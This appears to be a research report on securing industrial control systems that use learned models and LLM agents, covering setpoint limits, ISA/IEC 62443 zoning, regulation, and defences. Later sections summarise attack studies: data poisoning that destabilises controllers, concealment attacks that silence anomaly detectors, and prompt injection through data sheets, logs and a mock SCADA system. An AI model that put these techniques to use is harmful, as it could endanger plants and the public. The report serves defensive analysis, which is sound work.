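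Some announcements are too vague to count as evidence. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) is about a system for the plastics producer Borouge International. PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) is about a model for time-series data from the Chinese company Supcon at Jingbo Petrochemical. Both use the word "autonomous", which can mean anything from sorting alarms to moving valves.

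As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public example of an LLM writing commands to a production plant. Emerson and ControlRooms both present their agents as help for operators. ControlRooms' agents detect production problems early and help staff resolve them (Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). LLM agents have controlled equipment in experiments, and a company could be using one in a plant without publicising it.

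The results from Yokkaichi and Fadhili therefore support closed-loop use of small, specialised controllers, but do not automatically extend to LLM agents. An FKDPP controller takes measurements and outputs valve positions. It does not read maintenance notes or emails, so prompt injection cannot affect it, although false measurements can.

### What the limits do against an intruder

None of the published results show how these systems perform under attack. The tower's model handled rain, snow and changes in raw material, but nobody has reported what happens if someone falsifies its level readings or takes over its software.

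Supporters can reply that the surrounding protection is unchanged, because anyone who controls the model still faces the same interlocks and safety systems, as well as the limits on the model's output. In April 2026, Yokogawa announced a cybersecurity certification for its CENTUM VP control system and ProSafe-RS safety system. The certification supports this argument for the equipment, but it does not show how a learned policy responds to false data.

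If the tank's outlet closes, the ordinary controller stops the inflow when the water is one metre above the setpoint. The setpoint must therefore be below 3.5 metres to keep the water below the switch at 4.5 metres, and an upper limit of 3.4 metres leaves a margin of 10 centimetres. A lower limit of 2.5 metres keeps 5,000 litres in the tank, enough for more than eight minutes if the inlet fails. If the PLC enforces both limits and the model's account cannot change them, an intruder with a stolen password can no longer set the level to 4.8 metres. The PLC could also limit setpoint changes to 10 centimetres every five minutes. Moving the setpoint from 3.0 to 3.4 metres would then take at least four steps, which would give operators time to notice.

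The limits still depend on accurate readings, and a level sensor that reads 10 centimetres too low uses up the whole margin. An intruder can also do damage within the limits, for example by wearing out the valve by moving the setpoint up and down all day. At Yokkaichi, a permitted but badly chosen valve position could waste steam or spoil the product without triggering an interlock.

For the 2022 test, the companies used additional interface software to exchange data with the control system, and any such connection gives attackers another possible way in. Running the policy inside the field controller could remove that connection, but engineers would still have to load each new version, and an attacker who tampered with a version before it was loaded would not need a live connection to the plant.

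## The case for treating a model as one more component under existing standards

When a plant installs a new version of a controller's program, someone has to check where the file came from, who may load it and what the device can reach afterwards. A new version of a learned policy raises the same questions, and industrial security standards already describe how to answer them. On this view, learned models need no special rule. Engineers would place a model on the plant's network like any other device, restrict and monitor it, and use the plant's risk assessment to decide whether it may write setpoints.

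The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association that develops standards, came close to this view in November 2025. Its short position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, recommends the ISA/IEC 62443 series of security standards as a "flexible and comprehensive framework" for addressing current and future vulnerabilities. In its press release, ISA (2025) went further, saying such frameworks play a key role in making AI systems transparent, secure and reliable.

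The paper itself is more cautious, describing AI technology as "immature and poorly understood". It cites "a lack of clear standards" and calls for industry and governments to help write new ones. It also doesn't advise on where in a plant to put a model. ISA is the main developer of the series and offers training, so it has an interest in recommending its own standards. The case for the existing method therefore depends on how well that method works when an engineer applies it to a model.

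### Zones, conduits and security levels

ISA/IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of connections between zones. A company can then protect its controllers heavily without giving office printers the same protection.

The company first defines the system it wants to assess and estimates the worst consequences of an attack. It then divides the system into zones and conduits and compares the risk in each with the risk it is willing to accept. If the risk is too high, it assesses that risk in more detail and adds protection. Safety equipment needs a separate zone. If the company cannot separate it, the whole zone counts as safety-related, including any learned model inside it.

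Each zone and conduit receives a target security level from 1 to 4, which describes the kind of attacker it should withstand. The requirements become stricter with each level, as the rules for logging in show:

| Level | Attack to withstand | Login by people | Login by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | Required, but people may share an account | Not required |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means | Individual accounts | Required |
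| 3 | Sophisticated, by someone who knows control systems | Also a second factor from untrusted networks | Each program has its own identity |
| 4 | The same, with large resources and strong motivation | A second factor from every network | As at level 3 |

CISA's advice to give an AI system its own identity corresponds to level 3. A plant that aims only for level 2 could meet the standard even if its model shares an account with other software.

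Login is one of seven groups of requirements. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a guide to using the series for networked industrial devices and cloud services, describes the other six. They cover what each account may do, the integrity of the system, the confidentiality of its data, limits on where data can flow, quick responses to security events, and keeping the system available. A zone can have a different level for each group. For the tank, the company might choose level 3 for integrity and a lower level for confidentiality, since the water level is not very sensitive on its own. Level 1 may be too low, because a few days of readings would show an attacker how the controller responds.

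Security levels resemble the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, but a security level does not correspond to a probability, so an engineer cannot multiply it by the failure rate of a tank's high-level switch to calculate how often the tank will overflow.

### The zone and conduits of the tank's model

Giving the model its own zone is safer than having it share one with the historian, though sharing is possible because both run at level 3 of the Purdue model. The model reads site-wide data but also chooses a setpoint, normally a level 2 task. IEC advises that a component with functions from several levels may need its own zone, and Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* points out that a zone can consist of a single device. An intruder who takes over the model's server would then have to get through a conduit to reach anything else.

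The model's setpoint needs a conduit to reach the PLC. NIST's rule is that only adjacent levels may connect, so the model at level 3 should send its setpoint to a server at level 2, which passes it to the PLC at level 1. If a supplier hosts the model outside the plant, NIST's design routes the connection through a buffer network first.

With the limits that keep the water below the switch, the conduits could look like this:

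| Conduit | What it admits | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Historian to model | Level and flow readings | Changes to stored data |
| Model to level 2 server | One level setpoint every five minutes, between 2.5 and 3.4 metres | Valve positions, alarm limits, control logic and all other setpoints |
| Supplier to model | A new version that the company has tested and approved | A permanent connection |
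| Model to high-level switch | Nothing; the company does not build this conduit | Everything |

A simple firewall cannot enforce the second row because it checks only a message's source and destination, and a setpoint and a valve position can travel between the same two computers. The server therefore needs a rule for each data point. In its April 2026 guide to zero trust, CISA recommends this kind of control, with separate read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC. The model's account could read the level and write the setpoint, but could not write the alarm limit.

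The range limit belongs in the PLC as well, because an intruder who took over the server could bypass a check made only there. MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, recommends that programs check that each input is within its operating range and that the logic in the field controller enforce the range too. If an input is invalid, the program should use a predetermined safe value or enter a safe state, and log the event. For a proposed setpoint of 4.8 metres, the PLC might return to 3.0 metres and alert the operator.

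Restricting the model this tightly also makes it easier to monitor. NIST notes that OT traffic is more repetitive and predictable than office traffic, so unusual messages stand out. The tank's model sends a setpoint every five minutes, always to the same server, so a message that comes after two minutes or goes to a different address should raise an alarm. An LLM agent that calls different tools in a different order each time would be much harder to monitor this way.

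Before companies turn on an automatic response, NIST advises them to consider what it could do to the plant. It suggests placing systems that block suspicious traffic at the edge, such as in the buffer network, where a false alarm is less likely to interrupt control.

### Who is responsible for the model

The series assigns duties to roles. The asset owner, here the water company, is accountable for security throughout the system's life and decides how much risk is acceptable. An integration service provider designs and installs the system and checks its protection. A maintenance service provider looks after it and eventually takes it out of service. The product supplier develops and supports the components. For systems that use the cloud, IEC's 2025 guide adds the cloud service provider.

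A supplier that trains a learned model, hosts it and retrains it every month fills three of these roles at once, as product supplier, cloud provider and maintenance provider. The water company still bears the risk, but it may not know that the model has changed. IEC writes that the owner must authenticate the function an outside service performs, as well as secure the connection to it. For the tank, this means confirming that the model sending setpoints is the version the company tested.

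CISA's zero trust guide describes how a plant should handle a change to its control system. A board drawn from several disciplines reviews the change for technical soundness, safety, effects on production, and maintenance costs. Someone with the authority to approve it then does so, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. For a learned model, the backup would have to include the weights, the software that prepares the data, and the permitted range of setpoints.

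A supplier that retrains its model every month would trigger 12 such reviews a year. It could retrain less often, but then the model would take longer to adapt to a new housing estate or a different evening peak. A model that keeps learning while it runs fits the procedure only if the board approves the learning method and its limits in advance, instead of each new version.

### Zero trust in a plant

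The traditional way to protect a network is to guard its edge and trust whatever is inside. Zero trust removes that automatic trust, so people, devices and programs must prove their identity and permission whenever they request access. CISA (2026) published the guide with four other US departments and agencies on 29 April and addressed it to government and private operators of OT.

According to the guide, applying zero trust to OT in the same way as to IT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old controllers cannot verify identities, and a login that fails at the wrong moment can lock an operator out of the controls. CISA therefore wants emergency accounts that bypass the normal checks, expire quickly and are strictly audited. It also advises against connecting the plant's login system directly to the office's. If the tank's model used an office account, an intruder who stole office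 passwords could reach the model's write access without attacking the plant network first.

NIST suggests starting with equipment at level 3 and above, which is more likely to support the necessary technology. The model's server is a suitable candidate, but the tank's PLC may have to rely on the server in front of it.

How zero trust fits into ISA/IEC 62443 is less clear. CISA presents its guide as consistent with the series, and Control Global argues that a zone with only one device already supports zero trust. But IEC says in its December 2025 guide that the series does not yet discuss zero trust, and that the suitability of zero trust for industrial automation is still uncertain. The disagreement has little practical effect for the tank, because either approach gives the model its own identity and permission to write a single value.

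### What NIST's guide leaves open

NIST's 2023 guide arranges protection in five layers: security management, physical security, network security, hardware security and software security. An attacker who gets past one layer should meet another. The guide recommends making the rules for traffic leaving the control network as strict as those for traffic entering it. This matters for a model because it needs a steady supply of plant data and may send some of that data to its vendor.

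The architecture chapter mentions AI and machine learning only as examples of new technologies that a security strategy could leave room for. It does not explain where to put a model or how to test one, but its general advice still applies to the server that runs the model.

NIST has recognised the gap. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published on 22 January, proposed a fourth revision with new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning, digital twins, cloud services and other technologies. The comment period ended on 23 February. NIST had not posted a draft by May and appears not to have posted one since, so the 2023 edition remains the one to use.

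### A permitted command can still be wrong

Critics can object that these rules determine who may send a command, while the danger from a learned model often lies in the command itself. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 20 centimetres too low and the model proposes 3.4 metres. The model has a valid identity, uses the right conduit and stays within the permitted range. But the false reading has removed the margin below the switch, so if the outlet closes, the water reaches the switch even though nobody has broken a security rule.

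Zero trust does not help here, because it would confirm the model's identity and permission every five minutes and accept the setpoint each time. NIST acknowledges a related weakness at level 0, where many sensors and actuators cannot authenticate themselves, so an attacker can replay, change or invent their data.

Defenders of the existing standards can reasonably reply that ISA/IEC 62443 covers more than access. MITRE links its advice on operating ranges to two of the series' requirements, one on validating inputs and one on bringing outputs to a predetermined state when normal operation is no longer possible. The second also covers what the tank's controller should do when the model stops sending setpoints. For sensors that cannot authenticate themselves, NIST suggests a separate network that monitors their signals, or a digital twin, which simulates the plant as it runs and can expose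 false data.

They can add that no security standard guarantees that an operator or a PID controller will make the right decision either. Engineers deal with wrong decisions in the hazard analysis. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) explains how to apply the security series with the safety standard IEC 61508. Together, the two would protect the model's account from intruders and keep an independent switch for when the model is wrong.

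This reply works well for the tank, where one number passes through the conduit and limiting it to a simple range keeps it mostly harmless. It works less well when the safe range depends on many other values, because a fixed range is then either too wide to protect the plant or too narrow to be useful.

### Where learned models strain the method

In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Belliardi (2026) says that AI in manufacturing must still meet current security and safety standards, but doubts that they are enough. Belliardi also says that AI has great implications for the classical approach to security and safety. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, but gave this as a personal opinion at a NIST workshop in May 2026.

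Treating a model as one more component under existing standards assumes fixed roles, risks that engineers can estimate, and incidents that they can reproduce and fix with a patch. Belliardi points out that an autonomous agent can change roles, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and they may have to retrain the whole model instead of patching one faulty part.

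These problems affect some models less than others. A small controller with frozen weights can have a fixed role and always give the same output for the same measurements. Its failures may be hard to explain, but engineers can replay them. Treating such a controller as another device is realistic. The deployment at Yokkaichi largely took this approach, with limits and existing safety systems around the model.

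Existing standards fit an LLM agent less well. To be useful, the agent may need maintenance notes, manuals and messages from staff, each of which requires a conduit into its zone. A conduit can check that a setpoint lies between 2.5 and 3.4 metres, but it can't check a paragraph of text against a range, so prompt injection can reach the agent through a permitted note. ISA's paper lists prompt injection and "excessive agency", where a system has more freedom to act than it needs, among the "genuinely new forms of attack" on AI.

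AI standards do not yet fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, whatever their purpose. In *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, a presentation on ISO's work at the same workshop, Casasa (2026) found no standards for AI agents in production or for AI that connects decisions to physical actuation, and few tests of AI performance designed for manufacturing.

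Belliardi reported that an IEC group is preparing IEC 63718, a series on industrial agents with five parts planned at first, and that other groups are revising much of the 62443 series. Belliardi considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind. A company that connects an agent to its controls in December 2026 must therefore work out many of the details itself.

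### Where the law applies

ISA/IEC 62443 and NIST's guide are voluntary for private companies unless a contract or regulator requires them. Some plants also have to follow binding rules. US power grid rules mainly regulate connections, while European rules on AI and machinery depend on what the model does.

NIST gives CIP-005 as an example of a binding rule on network architecture. It is a reliability standard for the bulk electric system, the large power stations and transmission lines that supply the grid, so it does not apply to a water tank. It requires utilities to put important control systems behind an electronic perimeter, record a reason for each kind of access they permit, and deny all other access. A model outside the perimeter that writes setpoints to a covered power station has to meet this rule like any other software.

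The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its supplier must then meet requirements including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. A model that predicts overflows and shuts the tank's inlet would probably count. It is less clear whether a model that only chooses setpoints would count, because the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The independent switch would support the argument that a failure of the setpoint model does not endanger them.

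The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, until December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure. A company in the EU should check which date applies to its system.

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027; until then, the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a component that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights the supplier froze after training. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation, so protection against attackers becomes a legal safety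 requirement for new machines in the EU.

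## Is read-only access harmless?

A model with read-only access cannot send a command to the plant, and much of the case for keeping learned models out of the control path depends on this. But people and other software act on what a model produces. If its output is wrong, through an ordinary error or because someone tampered with its data, the plant can still end up in a dangerous state:

| Output | How it reaches the plant | Example at the tank |
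|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator follows it | The operator types in a setpoint of 3.8 metres |
| Controller design | An engineer loads the new controller | The valve responds too weakly because the design data were false |
| Alarm | Nobody acts, because no alarm sounds | A detector misses a drifting level reading and the water keeps rising |
| Document or code | An engineer relies on it | A data sheet gives the wrong height for the high-level switch |

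Read-only access removes the fastest way to cause harm, which is sending a command. The remaining ways all take longer, and most need a person's cooperation, so there are more chances to notice the mistake.

Bad advice can also do damage without recommending a setpoint. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant at two gas power plants and warn that a wrong explanation of an event's cause can mislead the people responding to it. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) raises the same concern about maintenance. If a model attributes the tank's high level reading to a sticking valve when the level sensor is at fault, staff may replace the valve and leave the faulty sensor in place.

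*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an LLM that helps engineers program PLCs. Its designers wanted to prevent its code from reaching running machinery unnoticed, so the model writes code only when the engineer asks for it, and the engineer decides when to compile it. A compiler finds code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it cannot check whether the code suits the plant. The demonstration machine sorts metal discs by colour, and the researchers had to explain its physical setup to the model because the list of inputs and outputs did not describe it.

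### A controller built on false records

Engineers can design a controller without first modelling the plant mathematically. They apply test inputs, record how the plant responds, and let software calculate the controller from the records. An attacker who alters those records, a form of data poisoning, can make the software produce a harmful controller. Unlike an attack that sends false data to a control centre, this one is over before the controller starts to work.

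*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such an attack can go. The attacker can change the recorded measurements but not the test inputs, and doesn't know the plant's equations or how the software calculates the controller.

A plant with a single variable is enough to show the principle:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

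Here x is the deviation from the target, u is the controller's correction, and x⁺ is the deviation one step later. Without a correction, the deviation grows by 20% at each step, as it might in a chemical reactor that produces more heat as it gets hotter.

Suppose the poisoned records suggest a factor of 0.6 instead of 1.2. The designer believes that deviations shrink on their own and only need a little help, so chooses u = −0.1x. The designer expects a factor of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which would halve the deviation at every step. The real factor is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the deviation grows by 10% a step:

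| Step | Expected deviation | Real deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.59 |

With true records, the designer would have chosen u = −0.7x to get the same factor of 0.5.

This attack makes the plant unstable only if the expected factor is 0.4 or more, because the real factor is always 0.6 higher than the expected one. A more cautious designer who aimed for an expected factor of 0 would get a real factor of 0.6, and deviations would still die out.

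A shift of 2 makes every design fail. The designer will always choose an expected factor between −1 and 1, because otherwise the controller would look unstable on paper. If the real factor is 2 higher, it lies between 1 and 3, so the deviation grows whatever the designer chooses. Digge and colleagues proved this for plants with any number of variables, provided that the controller calculates its correction as a fixed weighted sum of the measurements. They also proved that at least one design works if the records shift every factor by the same amount and that amount is less than 2.

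One test used a shift of 2 and 15 time steps of data from a simulated batch reactor with four variables. The design software reported a stable controller, but the reactor became unstable. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

However, such a large shift leaves traces. In the one-variable plant, the records would show a factor of −0.8 instead of 1.2, so the deviation would appear to alternate between too high and too low at every step. In the reactor test, the false measurements diverged from the true ones within a few steps. An engineer who knew the reactor would probably be suspicious, but that knowledge isn't built into software that computes a controller directly from data. As Digge and colleagues point out, engineers who build a model first have a natural opportunity to check the data.

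### False records that pass the check

A designer can also test the records with software. One method looks for the plant model that best fits the data and calculates an anomaly score from the remaining mismatch. Data that fit no plausible model get a high score.

*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of falsifications that leave this score unchanged, whatever the original data are. The false data fit a wrong model exactly as well as the true data fit the right one.

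A simple example is reversing the sign of every measurement. The records of the one-variable plant then fit x⁺ = 1.2x − u exactly, as if each correction pushed the plant in the opposite direction. The designer therefore chooses u = 0.7x to halve deviations at every step. Once the controller receives true measurements, the real factor is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, so deviations almost double at every step.

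Tsuboi and colleagues tried more complicated falsifications on a simulated suspension system with four variables. In the long run, the controlled system settles if the growth factor in the table is below 1 and is unstable if the factor is above 1.

| Falsification of the data | Growth factor | Anomaly score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
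| Earlier attack method, small change | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| Earlier attack method, large change | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |
| New method, unrestricted | 2.674 | Practically 0 | 23.2 |
| New method, restrained | 0.990 | Unchanged | 9.0 |

The new method caused the most severe instability without affecting the anomaly score, but only with large changes to the data. When the researchers limited those changes, the system remained stable. The earlier method needed much smaller changes, but the anomaly score would have exposed it.

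The attacker in this study also knows far more than the one in the study by Digge and colleagues, including the plant's true equations, the design method, the noise level and the anomaly test. The study assumes, often unrealistically, that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the inputs affect the plant. Anyone who works with the tank knows that opening the inlet raises the level, and would reject records that showed the opposite. But in a plant with dozens of connected variables, some effects are less obvious.

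A simple defence, which neither study tested, would be to try the new controller on a small deviation, with the old controller ready to take over. In the first example, the deviation after five steps should be 3% of its original size but would be 161%. Such a trial does not depend on the old records, but it can reveal only problems that occur under the conditions of the trial. Keeping a second copy of the records where the design team's software cannot change it would expose tampering in storage, but not measurements that were false when they arrived.

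Both studies concern controllers with simple linear formulas. A reinforcement-learning controller could also perform worse if engineers built its simulator from false data, but these proofs do not cover that case.

### Alarms that stay silent

Many plants could use a learned model only as a detector. It learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new ones differ. It cannot operate the valves, but if it raises no alarm during an attack, operators may keep running a process they would otherwise have stopped.

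*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) examines whether an attacker could hide from such detectors. The detectors were neural networks that reproduce the readings they receive. Their reproductions are less accurate for unusual data than for normal data, so a large error triggers an alarm.

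The researchers used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a real water distribution testbed in Singapore with 82. They measured recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags. On WADI, recall fell from 0.68 without concealment to 0.12 when an attacker who knew the detector altered 4 of the 82 sensors.

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector's internals could use a second neural network to make suspicious readings look normal. When the attacker had access to all sensors, this reduced the detector's recall to 0.31 on WADI and from 0.60 to 0.14 on the simulated network. Replaying old readings also worked well when the attacker replayed every sensor. In the simulated network, however, an attacker who controlled fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors caused more alarms by replaying old readings than by concealing nothing, because the old readings did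 not match the current ones.

Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the testbed while they manipulated its equipment in five ways. It caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were, although in this test the attacker could change all the readings.

In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) added the requirement that false readings obey the physical rules of the plant. For example, the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out, or a conventional check would detect the false readings. They also assumed that the attacker knew only the readings from compromised sensors and had no access to the detector, but had similar data for training a substitute.

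| System | Detector's accuracy before the attack | Accuracy on concealed false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated power grid, 10 to 15 of 46 readings compromised | 98.3% | 4.3% to 28.1% |
| Water treatment data, 2 to 7 flow readings compromised | 97.2% | 1.1% to 2.3% |

The two accuracy columns are not strictly comparable, because the first covers both normal and false readings while the second covers only false ones. But the drop in accuracy is far too large for this difference to explain. Controlling more sensors did not always help the attacker, because more readings then had to agree with each other.

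When Li and colleagues tried Erba and colleagues' method on the power grid, more than 90% of the false readings it generated broke the physical rules. A conventional check would have removed those readings even though the neural network accepted them. A plant that adds a learned detector should therefore keep its existing checks.

These studies are several years old, and later work has often used the same data. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) lists further evasion studies, several of them on WADI and the related water treatment testbed SWaT. Successful evasion on these testbeds does not show how a detector would perform in another plant.

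### Detectors on a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Each detector could raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three times a day with one reading every 30 seconds.

Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to both datasets. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged. "Classical" detectors use established statistical methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how readings normally vary together.

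| Disturbance | Real plant: classical | Real plant: neural | Simulator: classical | Simulator: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes, like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related readings moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

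A good result on the simulator did not guarantee a good result at the real facility. The neural detector that caught every drifting reading in the simulation caught only one in ten at the facility. The comparison slightly favours the classical type because it had four detectors and the neural type had two, but most of the differences between the types are very large.

A detector can reveal an attack even if it flags only a small share of the readings. An hour of drift contains 120 readings, so a detector that flags a tenth of them raises 12 alarms, which would stand out against three false alarms a day. Replay is the more serious gap, because the detectors flagged almost nothing during replays. A read-only detector also cannot make the small test changes that would expose a replay, so the plant's ordinary controller would have to make them.

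Blakely's figures may also be optimistic, because the disturbances, unlike those of Erba and colleagues, were not tailored to a particular detector, and the detectors had been trained on undisturbed data from the same period.

Blakely advises against choosing detectors by their average score, because different detectors miss different disturbances. One classical detector measures only how quickly readings change. It could not detect a constant error, because such an error doesn't affect the change from one reading to the next, but it detected four other disturbances perfectly. A plant is better off with two detectors that measure different things than with two similar ones.

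### When the training data contain an attack

A detector can also miss attacks from the start if its "normal" training data include an attack. This can happen without an intruder in the training system, for example if someone exports a month of readings from the historian without realising that an attack took place on one of the days.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on the SWaT data. They added attack readings to the normal training data in amounts from 1% to 10% and measured each detector's F1-score. This score combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. A perfect score is 1.

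The best detector on clean data, a neural network that analyses sequences of readings, scored 0.88. With 1% contamination, its score fell to 0.44. The scores of three detectors that compare new readings with similar old ones fell further, from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. If the training data contain an attack, a similar later attack closely matches old readings and looks normal to these detectors.

PCA's score started at 0.81 and never fell by more than 0.05, even in the worst test. Isolation forest, another simple method, lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean data. Robustness alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector.

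Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using clean data, which a plant with contaminated records might not have. They also did not choose the added readings to damage each detector as much as possible. A determined attacker might do better against PCA than these results suggest.

### Instructions hidden in plant documents

LLMs can also be attacked through prompt injection, because they read text that may contain hidden instructions. Such instructions cannot make a read-only model open a valve, but they can make it put false information into a report that staff may rely on.

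In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five LLMs convert industrial product data sheets, safety data sheets, maintenance notes, supplier offers, inspection notes and shipping documents into structured records. They planted instructions either in the source document or in the request to the model, and 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%) succeeded.

Instructions in the source document, which a dishonest supplier could plant, worked 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions in the request. The attacks' success rates differed even more between models, at 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a version of Claude Sonnet.

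Instructions to falsify a fact were the most dangerous kind. They succeeded in 97% of attempts in the maintenance task, every attempt against GPT-4o, and 45% of those against Claude Sonnet, which resisted almost everything else. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. For example, a false note about the height of the tank's switch would look like the genuine corrections in the same documents.

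Detecting an attack did not always prevent it from succeeding. In one case, Claude Sonnet flagged an instruction in a supplier's document to change the price, ignored the instruction and used the correct figure. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number seemed out of place, but repeated the number in its warning.

The documents were synthetic, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if telltale text appeared in the output. They did not check whether the rest of the record was correct or whether a person would have noticed the problem. They recommend checking important facts against several sources, but they did not test this defence. It should work well for a switch height that is also in the controller's settings.

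### Hostile entries in a log

Logs give attackers a more direct way to reach the model, because they record what outsiders do. For example, someone who tries to log in with a made-up username chooses text that the system then stores.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, gave GPT-4o-mini synthetic IT security logs and asked it to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test included 120 malicious events whose log entries contained text meant to influence the model. False claims of authority made the model classify 68% of these events as harmless. In the summary task, text that imitated the log's format succeeded 96% of the time. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never worked in the classification task.

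The researchers then tried three defences. The table gives the average success rate over four types of attack:

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Mark the log text as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Mark it and filter suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Mark it and allow only fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

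The defenses are weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. Marking the text as untrusted reduced the success rate of false authority in the classification task from 68% to 15%, but adding a fixed list of permitted answers raised it to 33%. A short list prevents the model from writing nonsense, but the model can still pick the wrong answer.

GPT-4o-mini is old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may resist these attacks better. Plant logs also give outsiders fewer chances to add text than IT logs do, because alarm descriptions and tag names (the labels of measurement points) are usually short and written by the plant's own engineers. Shift notes and comments in the historian can hold longer text, but to add any, an attacker normally needs access to the plant's systems or help from someone who has it.

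### No published test on a live control system

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of prompt injection through alarms, tag names or historian notes on a live control system. The nearest example is an experiment in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025), which used publicly available software to connect an LLM to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system. Hidden instructions made the model interact with the system in a way its user had not intended.

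That model had write access, so the experiment is better evidence about agents than about read-only assistants. The experiment also had no real process, operators or safety equipment. It does show that text can lead to control actions if nothing stands between the model and the controls. How often a read-only model would mislead control room operators is still unknown.

One way to reduce the risk may be to limit what the LLM does, as in the assistant that Fu and Gabriel describe. Their team first tried a model that reconstructed the control logic from printed diagrams, then an LLM agent that planned its own searches. Both added avoidable uncertainty and cost. In the final version, fixed software reads the official export of the control logic and performs the searches. The LLM's only roles are to help interpret some questions and to explain the evidence the software finds.

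This design makes the model less able to invent a connection between two parts of the plant, and a false diagram from an email would not enter the official export. The design does not protect against an attacker who changes the export itself, and the model can still explain correct evidence badly.

### What a copy of the plant's data gives a thief

Companies often copy the data a read-only model needs to systems outside the plant, where computing power is cheaper. One-way transfer keeps commands from coming back into the plant, but it does not protect the copied data. An intruder may find it easier to steal readings from a cloud service than from a controller behind several firewalls.

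Attackers can conceal an attack using little data. Erba and colleagues trained their concealment network on only 16 hours of normal WADI readings, and it still reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.24. Even if a plant deleted its copy of the readings after a day, it would still be storing more data than the attacker needs.

Stolen readings can also reveal how the process responds to commands. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), the attacker works out a model of a simulated process that adds fluoride to drinking water. The attacker then changes the process while the control system still receives plausible measurements. One of the study's two detectors was more reliable than the other when the attacker's model was inaccurate or the sensors were noisy. Less accurate data can thus make an attacker easier to catch.

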